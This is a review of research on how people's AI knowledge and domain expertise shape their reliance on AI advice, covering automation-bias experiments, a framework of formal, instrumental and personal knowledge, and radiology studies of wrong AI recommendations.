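Horowitz and Kahn observed what people do with advice, testing about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. The samples were representative of all adults, except in Russia and China, where they represented urban adults.

Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice pictures with feedback, they completed ten rounds, each with 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft with some of its features hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and the recommendations were right or wrong at random.

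Horowitz and Kahn were interested in automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy justifies. They predicted that people who knew nothing about AI would be wary of it, that people who knew a little would trust it too much, and that those who knew the most would rely on it about the right amount. Their model's estimates of how often people switched their answers after AI advice rise and then fall:

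| Measure of AI background | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge (quiz) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The bottom row comes from a model in which the log-odds of switching depend on the index, B, through the expression

1.289B − 1.547B²

plus terms for age, country and other factors. The first part makes switching more common as B rises, and the squared part eventually pulls it down again. The curve peaks where B = 1.289 / (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. Three quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31, so most people were on the rising part of the curve. The fall to 16% matches an index of 1, but the highest score in the sample was 0.86. At that score the same formula gives about 19%, hardly less than the 20% for people with no AI background.

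The raw averages peak much earlier, at an index of around 0.2, then fall and level off. The data therefore support a bend in the relationship, but the turning point is uncertain, and the sample includes few real ML experts, so it provides little evidence about what they do.

Like the switch fraction, these rates include changes after both right and wrong advice, so they do not measure over-reliance. Another analysis comes closer to measuring appropriate reliance. Among people who did badly in the practice rounds, the share of switches that corrected a mistake, rather than introducing one, rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. This is the best sign in the experiment that AI background helps people tell good advice from bad, although it covers only one subgroup.

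Horowitz and Kahn attribute the curve to a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overestimate themselves. This is a plausible interpretation of the table, which shows who switched, but they did not compare what participants thought they knew about AI with what they actually knew.

In the West Point follow-up, Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets the same aircraft task and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets scored higher on the AI index (0.41 on average, compared with 0.25) and got more of the practice pictures right (77%, compared with 52%). Across all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right, the public switched to a wrong recommendation 9.0% of the time and the cadets 3.9%. For only the rounds with wrong advice, the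 researchers' model estimates 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets.

AI background does not seem to explain the difference. When the researchers included it in the model alongside sex, age, attitudes to AI and practice accuracy, cadets were still less likely to follow wrong advice, but scores on the AI index had no detectable effect. The researchers tested only for a steady rise or fall, so they could have missed a curve like the one in the earlier survey. The cadets may have done better because of their military training or because they took the task more seriously. Timing may also have played a part, since the public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap does not matter because identifying aircraft requires no knowledge of technology, but people's experience of AI advice changed a great deal in those three years.

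They also report that the two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 45.1% and 44.4% of rounds. These counts almost certainly include rounds in which participants already had the right answer and kept it. Otherwise, the public would have had to reject nine out of ten correct recommendations, since they had 718 such rejections in 1,592 rounds and only about half of those rounds, or 800, can have contained correct advice. The counts therefore cannot show whether cadets were more willing to accept good advice.

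### AI experience and reactions to explanations

If different kinds of AI experience have opposite effects, a single experience score can hide both. Truss and colleagues found this pattern. Their participants saw charts that explained an AI model's predictions in seven scenarios, including credit risk and manufacturing defects. They saw each chart once alone and once with an explanation written by GPT-5.6 Sol, a large language model. On five-point scales, the written explanations raised participants' ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points and their trust in the prediction by 0.26 points.

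People who used AI more often gained more trust from the text, by about 0.19 points for each step up the frequency scale. Each step up the scale for use of explanation tools reduced the gain in trust by about 0.13 points and the gain in perceived understanding by 0.16 points. Frequent users of explanation tools already gave higher ratings, which left them less room to move up a five-point scale. They may also have needed the text less. A researcher who had averaged the two kinds of experience might have found that experience had no effect on the gain in trust.

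The analysis was exploratory and has limitations besides the doubtful question about explanation tools. Over 95% of participants used AI at least weekly, so the comparison is mostly between regular and very regular users. Only 75 of the 128 passed all the attention checks, although the main effects of the text were similar among those who did. Truss and colleagues did not test whether people trusted correct predictions more than wrong ones, so a gain in trust may be an improvement or may lead to over-reliance.

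By contrast, Nimmo and colleagues found in their study of toxic comments that self-rated prior AI experience did not predict how much participants engaged with the explanations, how well they understood the system (by their own rating or by the test) or how far they trusted it. Only age and openness, a personality trait, predicted test scores. Older participants and those higher in openness tended to score lower.

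But the participants' experience varied too little for this to be a strong test. On a scale from 0 to 10, nobody rated their experience above 6, and the standard deviation was less than one point. The result suggests that researchers can ignore small differences in self-rated experience among lay participants who check comments, but it can't be used to predict how a machine-learning engineer would have behaved.

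### AI literacy and judging one's own performance

People who work with AI also have to judge how well they are doing, because someone who overestimates their results has little reason to check them. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people used AI to solve 20 logic problems from the American law-school admission test. On average, they overestimated their scores by four points. Those with higher AI literacy judged their own performance less accurately.

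Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that the project grew to two experiments. They compared people with and without AI and promised extra pay for accurate self-estimates, which gave participants a reason to be careful. In a version of the announcement published under the same title by HIIT, a Finnish research institute, Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests that AI literacy may be too technical to help people work well with these systems.

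The link between AI literacy and poor self-assessment is a correlation, and it could result from how researchers measure literacy. On a self-rated scale, people who overrate their AI knowledge may also overestimate their test scores. A knowledge test would reduce that problem. It would also help to distinguish whether knowing about AI makes people overconfident or whether confident people claim to know about AI, two explanations that call for different remedies.

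*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) argues that the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which the least skilled people overestimate themselves most, describes these results badly. Participants using AI generally overestimated their performance, and those with greater AI literacy judged it less accurately. A short course for beginners would therefore be an incomplete remedy, because people who consider themselves good with AI may be among those who most need to check their work.

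### What ML expertise protects against

None of these studies shows that ML expertise by itself protects people from wrong advice. The best evidence in its favour comes from the aircraft task, where weak performers with an AI background made more helpful switches than those without one. But students who had taken a university course still read too much into unlabelled numbers, and AI-literate people still overestimated their scores.

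General knowledge of AI might help so little because someone who knows that models make mistakes still has to work out whether a particular recommendation is wrong. In the aircraft task that meant looking at the plane again, and in a hospital it means looking at the scan again, which takes domain expertise. Knowledge of AI can help people judge when a second look is worthwhile, but only if they know what kind of mistake the system tends to make.

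Practice with a particular tool is the most direct way to gain that knowledge, but these experiments hardly tested it. The robots, the aircraft adviser and the comment checker were all new to the participants, who used them for half an hour or less. A radiologist's familiarity with the software in their own department is a different kind of experience. The people compared also differed in much besides their knowledge of AI, so experiments that randomly assign AI-literacy training can give a firmer answer.

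## Formal, instrumental and personal knowledge

A university course on AI and a year of practice with a hospital's own software both count as ML expertise, but they prepare people for different mistakes. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) describes expertise by the type of knowledge (formal, instrumental or personal) and the context it concerns (machine learning, the data domain or the milieu, which is the setting in which the person encounters the AI system). This gives nine combinations, and one person can have knowledge in several of them.

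Suresh and colleagues presented the framework at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. They designed it for interpretability research, which studies how to explain a model's behaviour to the people who build it, use it or are affected by its decisions. Lai and colleagues borrowed it for experiments on how people decide with AI advice.

### The case against scales and roles

Earlier frameworks mostly sorted people either by level, from beginner to expert, or by role. Hong and colleagues, for example, divided people into model "builders", "breakers" and "consumers".

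Suresh and colleagues argue that ranking people by expertise assumes that everyone already knows what skilled performance consists of, and draws attention away from the skill itself. A ranking also tends to measure book learning and to miss what people learn by doing a job or living with a problem, as well as knowledge they carry over from other fields. In a study by Cai and colleagues, medical practitioners asked for a primer on AI, so they would be near the bottom of a scale of ML expertise. But they already knew from other clinical technology that a model's output would not be perfect, and they could list cases on which to test an AI assistant.

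Grouping people by role hides other differences between them. A doctor and a patient both use a diagnostic model's output to make decisions, the doctor about which treatment to offer and the patient about whether to accept it, but they probably need different explanations. Role-based frameworks also tend to reserve detailed debugging tools for the people who build models, although an auditor with less ML expertise might want them too. Someone who keeps the same role for years may also need different explanations as they get used to the system.

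These are good reasons not to treat a rank or job title as a full description of a person, but they do not show that rank predicts decisions badly. If the task is only to spot fractures, a single scale, such as scores on a fracture test, may predict participants' decisions better than any richer description. The grid should be more useful when a task draws on several kinds of knowledge.

### The nine cells

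Formal knowledge is codified theory like that in textbooks, which people acquire through long education. Instrumental knowledge is knowing how to apply that theory with tools, and people learn it through demonstration and practice. Personal knowledge exists only in the person who has it and is hard to write down. It includes memories of particular events, a sense of how one tends to react, and values absorbed from a culture.

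The machine-learning context covers what people need to know to develop, run or deploy models. The data domain is the subject the model's data describe, such as medicine for a diagnostic model or lending for a credit model. The milieu includes the physical surroundings, such as a courthouse or a living room, and the wider society and its history.

| Context | Formal | Instrumental | Personal |
|---|---|---|---|
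| Machine learning | The mathematics of how a model learns from data | Training a model with standard software | Knowing from past projects which settings to try first |
| Data domain | Textbook knowledge of symptoms and treatments | Taking and reading an X-ray | Remembering a similar patient from ten years ago |
| Milieu | Research on how past lending policy shaped a city | Everyday use of voice assistants and recommendation systems | Having grown up in a district where banks rarely lent |

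AI literacy does not have its own cell among the nine. Some of it belongs to the machine-learning row, but ordinary users' familiarity with AI products belongs to the milieu row. A researcher who asks only how often participants use AI is therefore asking mostly about one cell, which is not the one most people would associate with ML expertise.

### Fleck, Eraut and the origin of the types

The three types come from research on professional work. Fleck (1998), in *Expertise*, connected formal knowledge with status and influence inside organisations. He also distinguished kinds of knowledge that the grid does not separate, including informal knowledge, tacit knowledge and knowledge that applies only in particular circumstances. Suresh and colleagues grouped all of these under "personal" because they found too little in the interpretability literature to justify finer divisions.

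Their other model was Eraut (2010), who defined personal knowledge in *Knowledge, working practices, and learning* as whatever people bring to a situation that enables them to think, interact and perform. This is much broader than the third column of the grid. In *The Significance of Workplace Learning for Individuals, Groups and Organisations* (put online in 2020), Eraut and Hirsh list the contents of personal knowledge: practical skills, memories of cases, understanding of people, attitudes and emotions, and textbook knowledge in the form a person actually uses. A radiologist's knowledge of anatomy would be formal knowledge for Suresh and colleagues but part of personal knowledge for Eraut.

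In Eraut and Hirsh's account, people at work draw on knowledge that is already integrated and ready for use, unless they stop to deliberate. A radiologist who sees a tumour at a glance has used knowledge of anatomy, practice in reading images and memories of earlier patients together. The score for that decision reflects all three, so a researcher who wants to measure them separately needs other evidence, such as a written anatomy test, or cases that differ in the type of knowledge they require.

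### What 58 papers mention

To check whether the grid could describe existing research, Suresh and colleagues applied it to 58 papers on interpretability. At least two of them coded each paper, noting the kinds of knowledge that it attributed to the people it discussed, and they settled disagreements by discussion. They found this many papers for each cell:

| Context | Formal | Instrumental | Personal |
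|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 15 | 23 | 2 |
| Data domain | 19 | 17 | 12 |
| Milieu | 4 | 10 | 13 |

Every cell has at least two papers, so the categories correspond to things that researchers write about. This is a weak test, however, because personal knowledge is broad enough to include almost anything the other two categories leave out, and Suresh and colleagues used some of the same literature to develop the framework.

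Instrumental ML knowledge, such as a data scientist's, appears in 40% of the sampled papers. Formal knowledge of the milieu, held by ethicists, ethics committees and students of information policy, appears in 7%. Suresh and colleagues conclude that interpretability research has neglected people who understand the society in which a system operates. That is a fair reading of this sample, but they didn't draw it at random. They searched by keyword, followed citations, and left out papers that mentioned users only in passing.

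The table counts papers, not participants, so it cannot show how common each kind of knowledge is among people who use AI. Only two papers mention personal ML knowledge, yet most experienced engineers probably have some, since tricks of the trade are the main example of it. Some of the 58 papers are frameworks or reviews with no participants, and one paper can count in several cells, which is why the table adds up to 115. Most importantly, the coding recorded what the papers said about people's knowledge, not whether that knowledge changed people's decisions, so the 23 papers in the largest cell do not show that instrumental ML knowledge matters most.

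### Four participants in a diagnosis experiment

The grid becomes more useful to an experimenter when it leads to different predictions for different people. Suppose an invented AI system looks at a chest X-ray and a short summary of the patient's record, and advises whether a lung has collapsed. It makes four kinds of mistake:

- It takes a fold of skin for the edge of a collapsed lung.
- It reports a collapse whenever it sees a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to let trapped air out, even if the lung has expanded again. Most of the collapsed lungs in its training images had a drain beside them.
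- It misses small collapses if the patient was lying down, because the air then gathers at the front of the chest and is hard to see.
- It reports a collapse after an old lung operation has changed how the chest looks, if the record fails to mention the operation.

Four people judge the same images with the system's advice and get no feedback. They have different knowledge:

| Participant | Machine learning | Data domain | Milieu |
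|---|---|---|---|
| Senior radiologist new to AI | Almost none | Formal, instrumental and personal | Personal: how the hospital works |
| Resident (a doctor in specialist training) who uses AI daily | Instrumental: one department's software | Formal, some instrumental, little personal | Personal: the pressures of a night shift |
| Data scientist | Formal, instrumental and personal | None | Instrumental: everyday AI products |
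| Patient | None | Personal: their own illness | Personal: being treated in this hospital |

The senior radiologist has seen hundreds of skin folds and should catch the system's mistakes on them. They should also notice when a lung beside a drain has expanded again. Both mistakes are visible in the image to someone with enough practice. But a radiologist new to AI has no reason to expect the system to fail more on some kinds of image than on others. So when it misses a collapsed lung in a patient who was lying down, the radiologist should catch the mistake no more often than they would have found the collapse unaided, and perhaps less often.

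The prediction for the resident depends on which software they use every day. If it has the same weakness, they will have learned to look twice when the patient was lying down, and they should find more of those collapses than their unassisted accuracy would suggest. If it handles such images well, their habit of trusting it could lead them to find fewer. In either case, the resident should miss more skin folds than the senior radiologist.

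The data scientist can't recognise a collapsed lung but may notice, after a dozen images, that the model reports a collapse whenever there is a drain. Someone who has trained image classifiers would suspect that the model had learned to detect the drain. The data scientist would probably then reject all these reports, including the correct ones, because they can't tell from the image whether the lung has re-expanded. An experimenter who counted only how often participants rejected wrong advice would mistake the data scientist for an expert. Counting how often they rejected correct advice as well would reveal the mistake.

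The patient should catch the missing operation, but only on their own scan. They have no relevant knowledge of other people's scans and should mostly follow the advice on those. An experiment that shows every participant the same strangers' X-rays would therefore find no benefit from the patient's knowledge, however much they had.

A single scale from novice to expert would rank the radiologist first, the resident second and the other two last for every kind of mistake. On the grid, the order should change with the kind of mistake. Researchers could test this by reporting results separately for each kind, since total accuracy would hide any change in order. If the radiologist came first on all four, the single scale would have predicted the results just as well.

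Suresh and colleagues don't make predictions of this kind. In addition to the grid, each prediction here needed an analysis of what it takes to notice a particular mistake.

### A loan decision without the milieu

When Lai and colleagues adopted the framework, they kept the domain and ML contexts but left out the milieu. In their example, how well doctors decide with a diagnostic tool depends on all three types of domain knowledge and on instrumental ML knowledge. The milieu may add little for a doctor alone with an image, but it probably matters more in loan approval, another task in their survey.

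In the United States, lenders and federal agencies once marked neighbourhoods, many of them Black, as too risky for mortgages, a practice called redlining. Suppose a bank's model recommends rejecting an applicant from such a neighbourhood because the applicant has a short credit history and a home of low value. Two loan officers with the same training in lending and equally little knowledge of ML review the case, but one grew up nearby and remembers banks refusing to lend there. The other officer considers both reasons for rejection sound, while the one who grew up nearby sees the low value and short history as partly the result of those refusals and asks for other evidence, such as years of rent paid on time.

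With only two contexts, a researcher would record these officers as identical and could not explain their different decisions. Suresh and colleagues use lending to make a similar point about explanations. They consider an explanation incomplete if it describes gaps in the data but not the policies that produced them.

Knowing the history does not necessarily improve a person's forecasts. Low house values might predict default regardless of their cause, so the officer who overrides the model might approve more loans that go unpaid. The knowledge more clearly affects which cases a person questions and what they consider a mistake. An experiment that scores decisions only by whether borrowers repaid would miss most of that effect, even if it included both officers.

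Researchers who leave out the milieu can still record some of it under the data domain. A lender's training may cover discrimination law, for example, and the South Asian loan officer imagined by Ehsan and colleagues knows how local farmers earn their money, which is part of knowing about lending. But researchers can easily forget a context that has no row of its own. The milieu accounts for 27 of the 115 entries in the count of 58 papers, so leaving it out discards almost a quarter of what Suresh and colleagues found.

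### Objections to the grid

Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that personal knowledge is hard to observe. They found it the most difficult type to define, and they see better ways of drawing it out as an opportunity for research. Eraut is less optimistic, arguing that personal knowledge can only be observed through a series of whole performances, each of which uses several kinds of knowledge. Eraut and Hirsh add that people take much of what they learn at work for granted and are unaware of its influence, so a questionnaire would miss it.

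Experimenters still have two partial remedies. They can question people closely about particular incidents, as researchers did with the neonatal nurses. They can also use the swapping test of Alur and colleagues, which can show that such knowledge exists but not which cell it belongs to.

The boundaries between cells are also unclear. Suresh and colleagues count a patient's experience of an illness as knowledge of the data domain but a loan applicant's experience of banks as knowledge of the milieu, on the grounds that finance is part of everyday life, though illness is too. Their coding of doctors has a similar problem. It puts medical experts' growing familiarity with computer-aided diagnosis under machine learning but hospital departments' adoption of decision-support technology under the milieu, so the resident in the example could go in either row.

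They answer that the framework is provisional and that later researchers should split categories that prove too broad. They name personal knowledge and the milieu as the most likely candidates. Splitting the milieu is more urgent, because it mixes what people know with where they are. A queue of customers at the desk may change a loan officer's decision, but it isn't something the officer knows, and an experimenter should record it separately. The unclear boundaries matter little in a single experiment if the researchers describe the knowledge itself ("has used this software for a year") and not just its cell. They matter more for counts such as the one of 58 papers, where choosing a different cell changes the result.

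No validated questionnaire or test covers all nine cells. The one ready-made scale that Suresh and colleagues suggest, the Preference for Intuition and Deliberation scale, measures how people like to think rather than what they know. Even if a complete instrument recorded each cell only as present or absent, there would be 2⁹ = 512 possible profiles, more than twice the number of participants in an experiment with 240 people. Researchers therefore have to choose the one or two cells that matter for their task. The grid can help them make that choice and decide which people could stand in for others or what to report.

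The most serious objection is that Suresh and colleagues built the framework to describe people who need explanations, not to predict how accurately those people decide. They tested how well it describes published papers and illustrated its other uses with imagined cases, but ran no experiment. They deliberately separate people's knowledge from their needs, so that a patient as well as an engineer can be someone who wants to correct a model. This avoids stereotypes, but it means that a person's place on the grid implies little about their behaviour, even in the field the grid was made for. Suresh and colleagues call the framework's value for designing and comparing user studies speculative. To test that value, researchers would have to check whether a person's cell in the grid predicts which mistakes they catch better than a job title or a test score does.

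### Later versions, 2022 to 2026

Later researchers have used the grid mainly to sort people. *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems* (2022) assigns cells to four groups. Developers get all three types of ML knowledge, domain experts get formal and instrumental knowledge of the domain, and the people a system makes decisions about get personal knowledge of the domain and the milieu. This keeps the milieu but brings back the fixed roles that the grid was meant to replace. It also gives experts no personal knowledge, which leaves out the senior radiologist's memory of earlier scans.

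*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) used the grid to classify the users in 82 studies but changed the definitions. In the review, a doctor who is self-taught in ML has personal ML knowledge. Under the original definitions, a doctor who learned the mathematics from a textbook at home would have formal knowledge. Two teams using different definitions could therefore put the same doctor in different cells, so readers can't safely combine their results. The review also excluded 18 studies because the participants had no knowledge relevant to the task, so it offers little help in comparing experts with lay participants.

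*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) divides knowledge differently, into knowledge of the domain, of data analysis and of AI. The data analysis category is a useful addition because an epidemiologist may be excellent at statistics without knowing how a neural network works, and the grid has no obvious place for that. But this division leaves out milieu and personal knowledge.

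*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), by contrast, argues that most users fit one of three types. One is the domain expert, who knows a field deeply but knows little or nothing about ML. This describes the senior radiologist well, but none of the three types fits the resident well, whose daily practice with AI is the reason to expect different results.

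Studies still often describe expertise in simple levels. Among the studies in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* that reported domain knowledge, 35 had domain experts, 18 had participants with various levels of knowledge and two had participants with none.

The most detailed recent measure, in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), scores people from 0 to 5 on seven data science skills rather than using the grid. The skills include modelling, statistical inference, communication and handling messy data. Each score combines years of experience, how often the person does such work with and without AI, and their confidence in their ability. Participants differed in which skills they were expert in, as well as in how much expertise they had, which supports the complaint about single scales. But the scores mix practice with self-confidence,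 and participants could score highly on a skill without demonstrating it. The researchers then averaged expertise into a single number and combined it with trust in AI to sort participants into four profiles. As a result, someone who is strong in modelling but weak in communication can end up in the same profile as someone with the opposite strengths.

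## How the effect of AI advice differs between experts and novices

Domain expertise could change how highly people rate AI advice, how often they follow it and how much it improves their accuracy. These do not have to change together, since an expert may rate the advice poorly but still follow it, and a novice may follow it often without becoming more accurate. The largest direct comparisons come from radiology, where researchers can give the same images to doctors with different training.

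### Radiologists and other physicians

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. For each X-ray, the doctors read a short description of the patient and a suggested diagnosis, rated the quality of the advice and gave a final diagnosis. Each doctor received wrong advice on two randomly chosen cases and correct advice on the other six, whereas all the advice in the team's 2023 experiment was correct.

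Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some doctors that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Any difference between the two groups must therefore come from the label, not the content.

Radiologists rated the advice 0.53 points lower when it had the AI label (p = 0.001). Among the other physicians the drop was 0.22 points, which could be chance. The difference between these two drops could also be chance (p is about 0.16, based on the published standard errors), so it is weak evidence that the label affected the groups differently. The evidence that radiologists were better at recognising bad advice is much stronger. They rated wrong advice a full point below correct advice, while the other physicians rated it 0.40 points below.

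The AI label had no detectable effect on the accuracy of either group's diagnoses. If the researchers had collected only ratings, they might have concluded that radiologists resist AI advice, when in fact the radiologists were just as accurate, or inaccurate, under either label. Whether the advice was correct mattered far more:

| | Radiologists | Internal and emergency physicians |
|---|---|---|
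| Wrong in both cases with wrong advice | 28% | 42% |
| Right in one of the two | 44% | 41% |
| Right in both | 28% | 17% |
| Average accuracy with wrong advice | about 50% | about 38% |
| Average accuracy with correct advice | about 90% | about 75% |

The last two rows are calculated from the published shares and differences. Radiologists were more accurate whether the advice was correct or wrong, and the gap in the first row is larger than chance would usually produce (p is about 0.015). But wrong advice lowered accuracy, compared with correct advice, by almost the same amount in both groups (40 percentage points for radiologists and 38 for the others), so the radiologists' training did not make their diagnoses clearly less dependent on the advice.

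Gaube and colleagues call the doctors in the first row susceptible, meaning that they followed wrong advice every time they received it. However, two cases with wrong advice are too few to identify such people. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of being right on each of these cases, about 25% would get both wrong and 25% would get both right, close to the 28% the researchers found for each. Chance may therefore explain why neither years of experience nor any other recorded characteristic predicted who was susceptible.

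Nobody in the experiment diagnosed an X-ray without advice, so there is no way to tell how much correct advice helped either group. Some doctors who gave the wrong diagnosis would probably have missed the abnormality anyway. The researchers also inferred expertise from the doctors' specialty instead of testing it separately. The cases suggest that a narrower skill matters, because wrong advice made a large difference on two X-rays with abnormalities in places where doctors often miss them, behind the heart and at the top of the lungs.

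A similar 2024 experiment also found large effects of wrong advice. According to *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*, a news report from the radiologists' society RSNA, 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, read eight chest X-rays with a simulated AI assistant. When the assistant marked the suspicious area with a box, average accuracy was 92.8% with correct advice and 23.6% with wrong advice. When it instead showed similar images from earlier patients, accuracy was 85.3% and 26.1%, respectively. These averages combine radiologists and other physicians, so we can learn little from them about the value of a radiologist's training. Still, the sample was 60% radiologists and was wrong in about three quarters of the cases with wrong advice. Both groups accepted the AI's diagnosis more quickly when it came with a box, whether or not it was correct.

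### Experts who discount advice

Outside radiology, researchers often describe experts as too reluctant to take AI advice and novices as too willing. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) cites several earlier studies for this view. It reports that professional forecasters in a study by Logg and colleagues (2019) valued algorithmic advice less than lay people did, which made the forecasters less accurate. Expertise in that study meant belonging to the profession. It also cites work by Nourani and colleagues (2020) on first impressions of AI systems as evidence that domain expertise lowers trust and that novices over-rely on AI. First impressions could well matter more for experts, who can recognise early mistakes that a novice would miss.

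The 2026 experiment tested AI abstention, in which a system gives advice on some decisions and withholds it on others. The researchers recruited 600 people through Prolific and analysed data from 455 of them. Participants rated their own financial skills, and the researchers classed the top 30% (115 people) as experts, though they were not financial advisers.

Each participant made eight decisions, for example about credit cards or retirement savings. They answered first, then saw the AI's message and could change their answer. Every question had two good answers and two or three poor ones, and all the AI's recommendations were good. One group received advice on all eight decisions. In the other group, the AI gave no advice on two of the third to sixth decisions, after instructions that it would advise only when it judged its input to be useful. On the last two decisions, both groups received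 a recommendation that differed from their first answer, and the researchers counted how often people switched to it:

| | AI had always advised | AI had sometimes withheld advice |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Withholding advice made self-rated experts more willing to accept later advice. Among other participants, acceptance fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, though this fall could be chance. The effects on the two groups differed significantly (p = 0.016), so an experimenter who tested only one group and assumed the result held for the other would have been wrong.

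When the AI always advised (left-hand column), self-rated experts switched about half as often as other people, which is closer to the usual claim about experts. Not all of this was under-reliance, because anyone whose first answer was already good lost nothing by keeping it. Among experts whose first answer was poor, acceptance fell from 56.7% early in the experiment to 41.4% later when the AI always advised, but rose slightly, from 60.6% to 67.2%, when it sometimes withheld advice. These figures are based on only 182 answers. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the decline to the effort of repeatedly weighing advice against one's own opinion, and self-rated experts did report less mental effort when the AI sometimes withheld advice.

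When the researchers replaced the self-ratings with participants' accuracy before advice, they no longer detected a difference in the effect of abstention between more and less skilled people. They conclude that people's belief in their own competence matters here, not the competence itself. That may be right, but accuracy on a handful of questions is a rough measure of financial skill, which makes a real difference harder to detect.

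*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) also relied on self-ratings, in this case of investment experience. In the study, 240 people ranked three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments, discussed them with an AI system and ranked them again. The AI argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned regardless of the participant's own. All 240 had invested before. The researchers compared the 152 who rated themselves beginner or intermediate with the 88 who rated themselves advanced or expert.

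The less experienced investors felt more influenced by the AI (5.14 compared with 4.29 on a seven-point scale) and gained more confidence in their rankings. They also changed their rankings more often (52.0% compared with 38.6%) and moved them further towards the AI's. But the analysis was exploratory, and these differences in behaviour were no longer significant once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The more experienced investors rated the AI as more honest and ethical, even though they felt less influenced by it. The radiologists showed roughly the reverse pattern, which is another reason not to infer how much people rely on an AI from how they rate it.

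Rahman and colleagues deliberately chose companies that investors could reasonably rank in any order. A beginner who adopted the AI's ranking may therefore have been no worse off, so the experiment can show who changed their mind but not who over-relied on the AI.

### Experts and novices who delegate a task

When people work with AI agents, which carry out whole tasks, expertise can affect how they divide the work as well as whether they accept an answer. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, 20 professionals at a technology company had 30 minutes to build a model predicting which employees would leave, with an AI agent to write the code. The data did not show who had left, so participants had to construct a substitute measure of leaving. In the researchers' trials, an agent given only the task description built this measure from the same variables it then used as predictors.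 The resulting model appears more than 90% accurate but is circular, and 11 of the 20 submitted notebooks contained this mistake.

One study split participants by self-rated data-science expertise into eight experts and 12 novices. The novices' notebooks were about 15 percentage points more complete, and half of the novices produced a fully working analysis with example results, compared with two of the eight experts. But the experts understood their own work better, averaging 51% on questions about what they had built, compared with 22% for novices. Among participants who had got far enough to be asked, four of seven experts and one of ten novices could say which variables their model used. Two experts and no novices noticed that their model was circular.

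Expertise did not guarantee understanding, as three experts scored zero. The experts with low scores had left most of the work to the agent, and one gave the job to several agents at once and ran out of time before checking the result. With so few participants, the comparison between experts and novices is best treated as a source of hypotheses. Everyone used AI for the main task, so the experiment also can't show whether AI helped experts or novices more.

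### 140 radiologists with and without AI

*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence against simple rules about expertise. The study measured how much AI predictions helped each of 140 radiologists on 15 diagnostic tasks, such as detecting a collapsed lung or a broken rib on a chest X-ray.

For each task, the radiologist gave a probability from 0 to 100 that the finding was present. The researchers compared this with the average judgement of five chest specialists who each had at least ten years of experience. If the specialists' average was 95 and the radiologist said 80, the error was 15 points. A radiologist's gain from AI was how much their average error fell when they could see the AI's probabilities.

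Of the 140 participants, 107 read 60 patients' X-rays, half with AI and half without. The other 33 read the same 60 patients' X-rays both ways, in sessions at least two weeks apart. Everyone had practised with the AI system and seen examples of its predictions before the experiment.

Gains from AI varied widely among radiologists. Across all tasks combined, one radiologist's error fell by 1.4 points with AI and another's rose by 1.3, while average errors without AI ranged from about 6 to 14 points. To see what a perfect predictor of gains could achieve, Yu and colleagues divided the radiologists into those with above-median and below-median gains. Errors fell by 0.47 points in the above-median group and rose by 0.36 in the below-median group, a difference of 0.83 points.

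They then tried to predict the gains from three facts that 136 of the radiologists had reported in a survey: whether they had more than six years of experience, whether they specialised in chest imaging and whether they had used AI tools before. The radiologists predicted to gain less gained 0.09 points on average, and those predicted to gain more gained 0.07. None of the three facts predicted the gains on its own either.

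These averages have margins of error of about ±0.32 points, so experience could still have a modest effect that the study missed, but it is unlikely to account for most of the variation. The result also applies only to differences among radiologists, because the study included no emergency physicians or lay participants. Comparing across such groups covers a much wider range of skill than comparing radiologists with five and fifteen years of practice.

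The AI's accuracy better predicted whether its advice helped. When the AI's probability was within 20 points of the specialists' average, radiologists' errors fell by 0.68 points. In the rare cases when it was more than 80 points off, radiologists' errors rose by 16.8 points. As in the experiment by Gaube and colleagues, trained radiologists could not reliably ignore bad advice.

### What the radiology reviews found

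Many smaller studies have compared junior and senior readers, with mixed results. Li, Pehrson and colleagues (2021), in *The Added Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Physicians' Performance*, reviewed 38 studies of chest imaging. They cite six in which less experienced physicians benefited more and two in which more experienced ones did. Two of the studies in the review, both on small growths in the lung, illustrate the disagreement. The figures are areas under the curve (AUC), the probability that a reader rates a random patient with the condition as more suspicious than one without it:

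| Study | Less experienced readers | More experienced readers |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 0.76 to 0.96 | 0.91 to 0.96 (not significant) |
| Oda and colleagues | 0.770 to 0.788 (not significant) | 0.848 to 0.883 |

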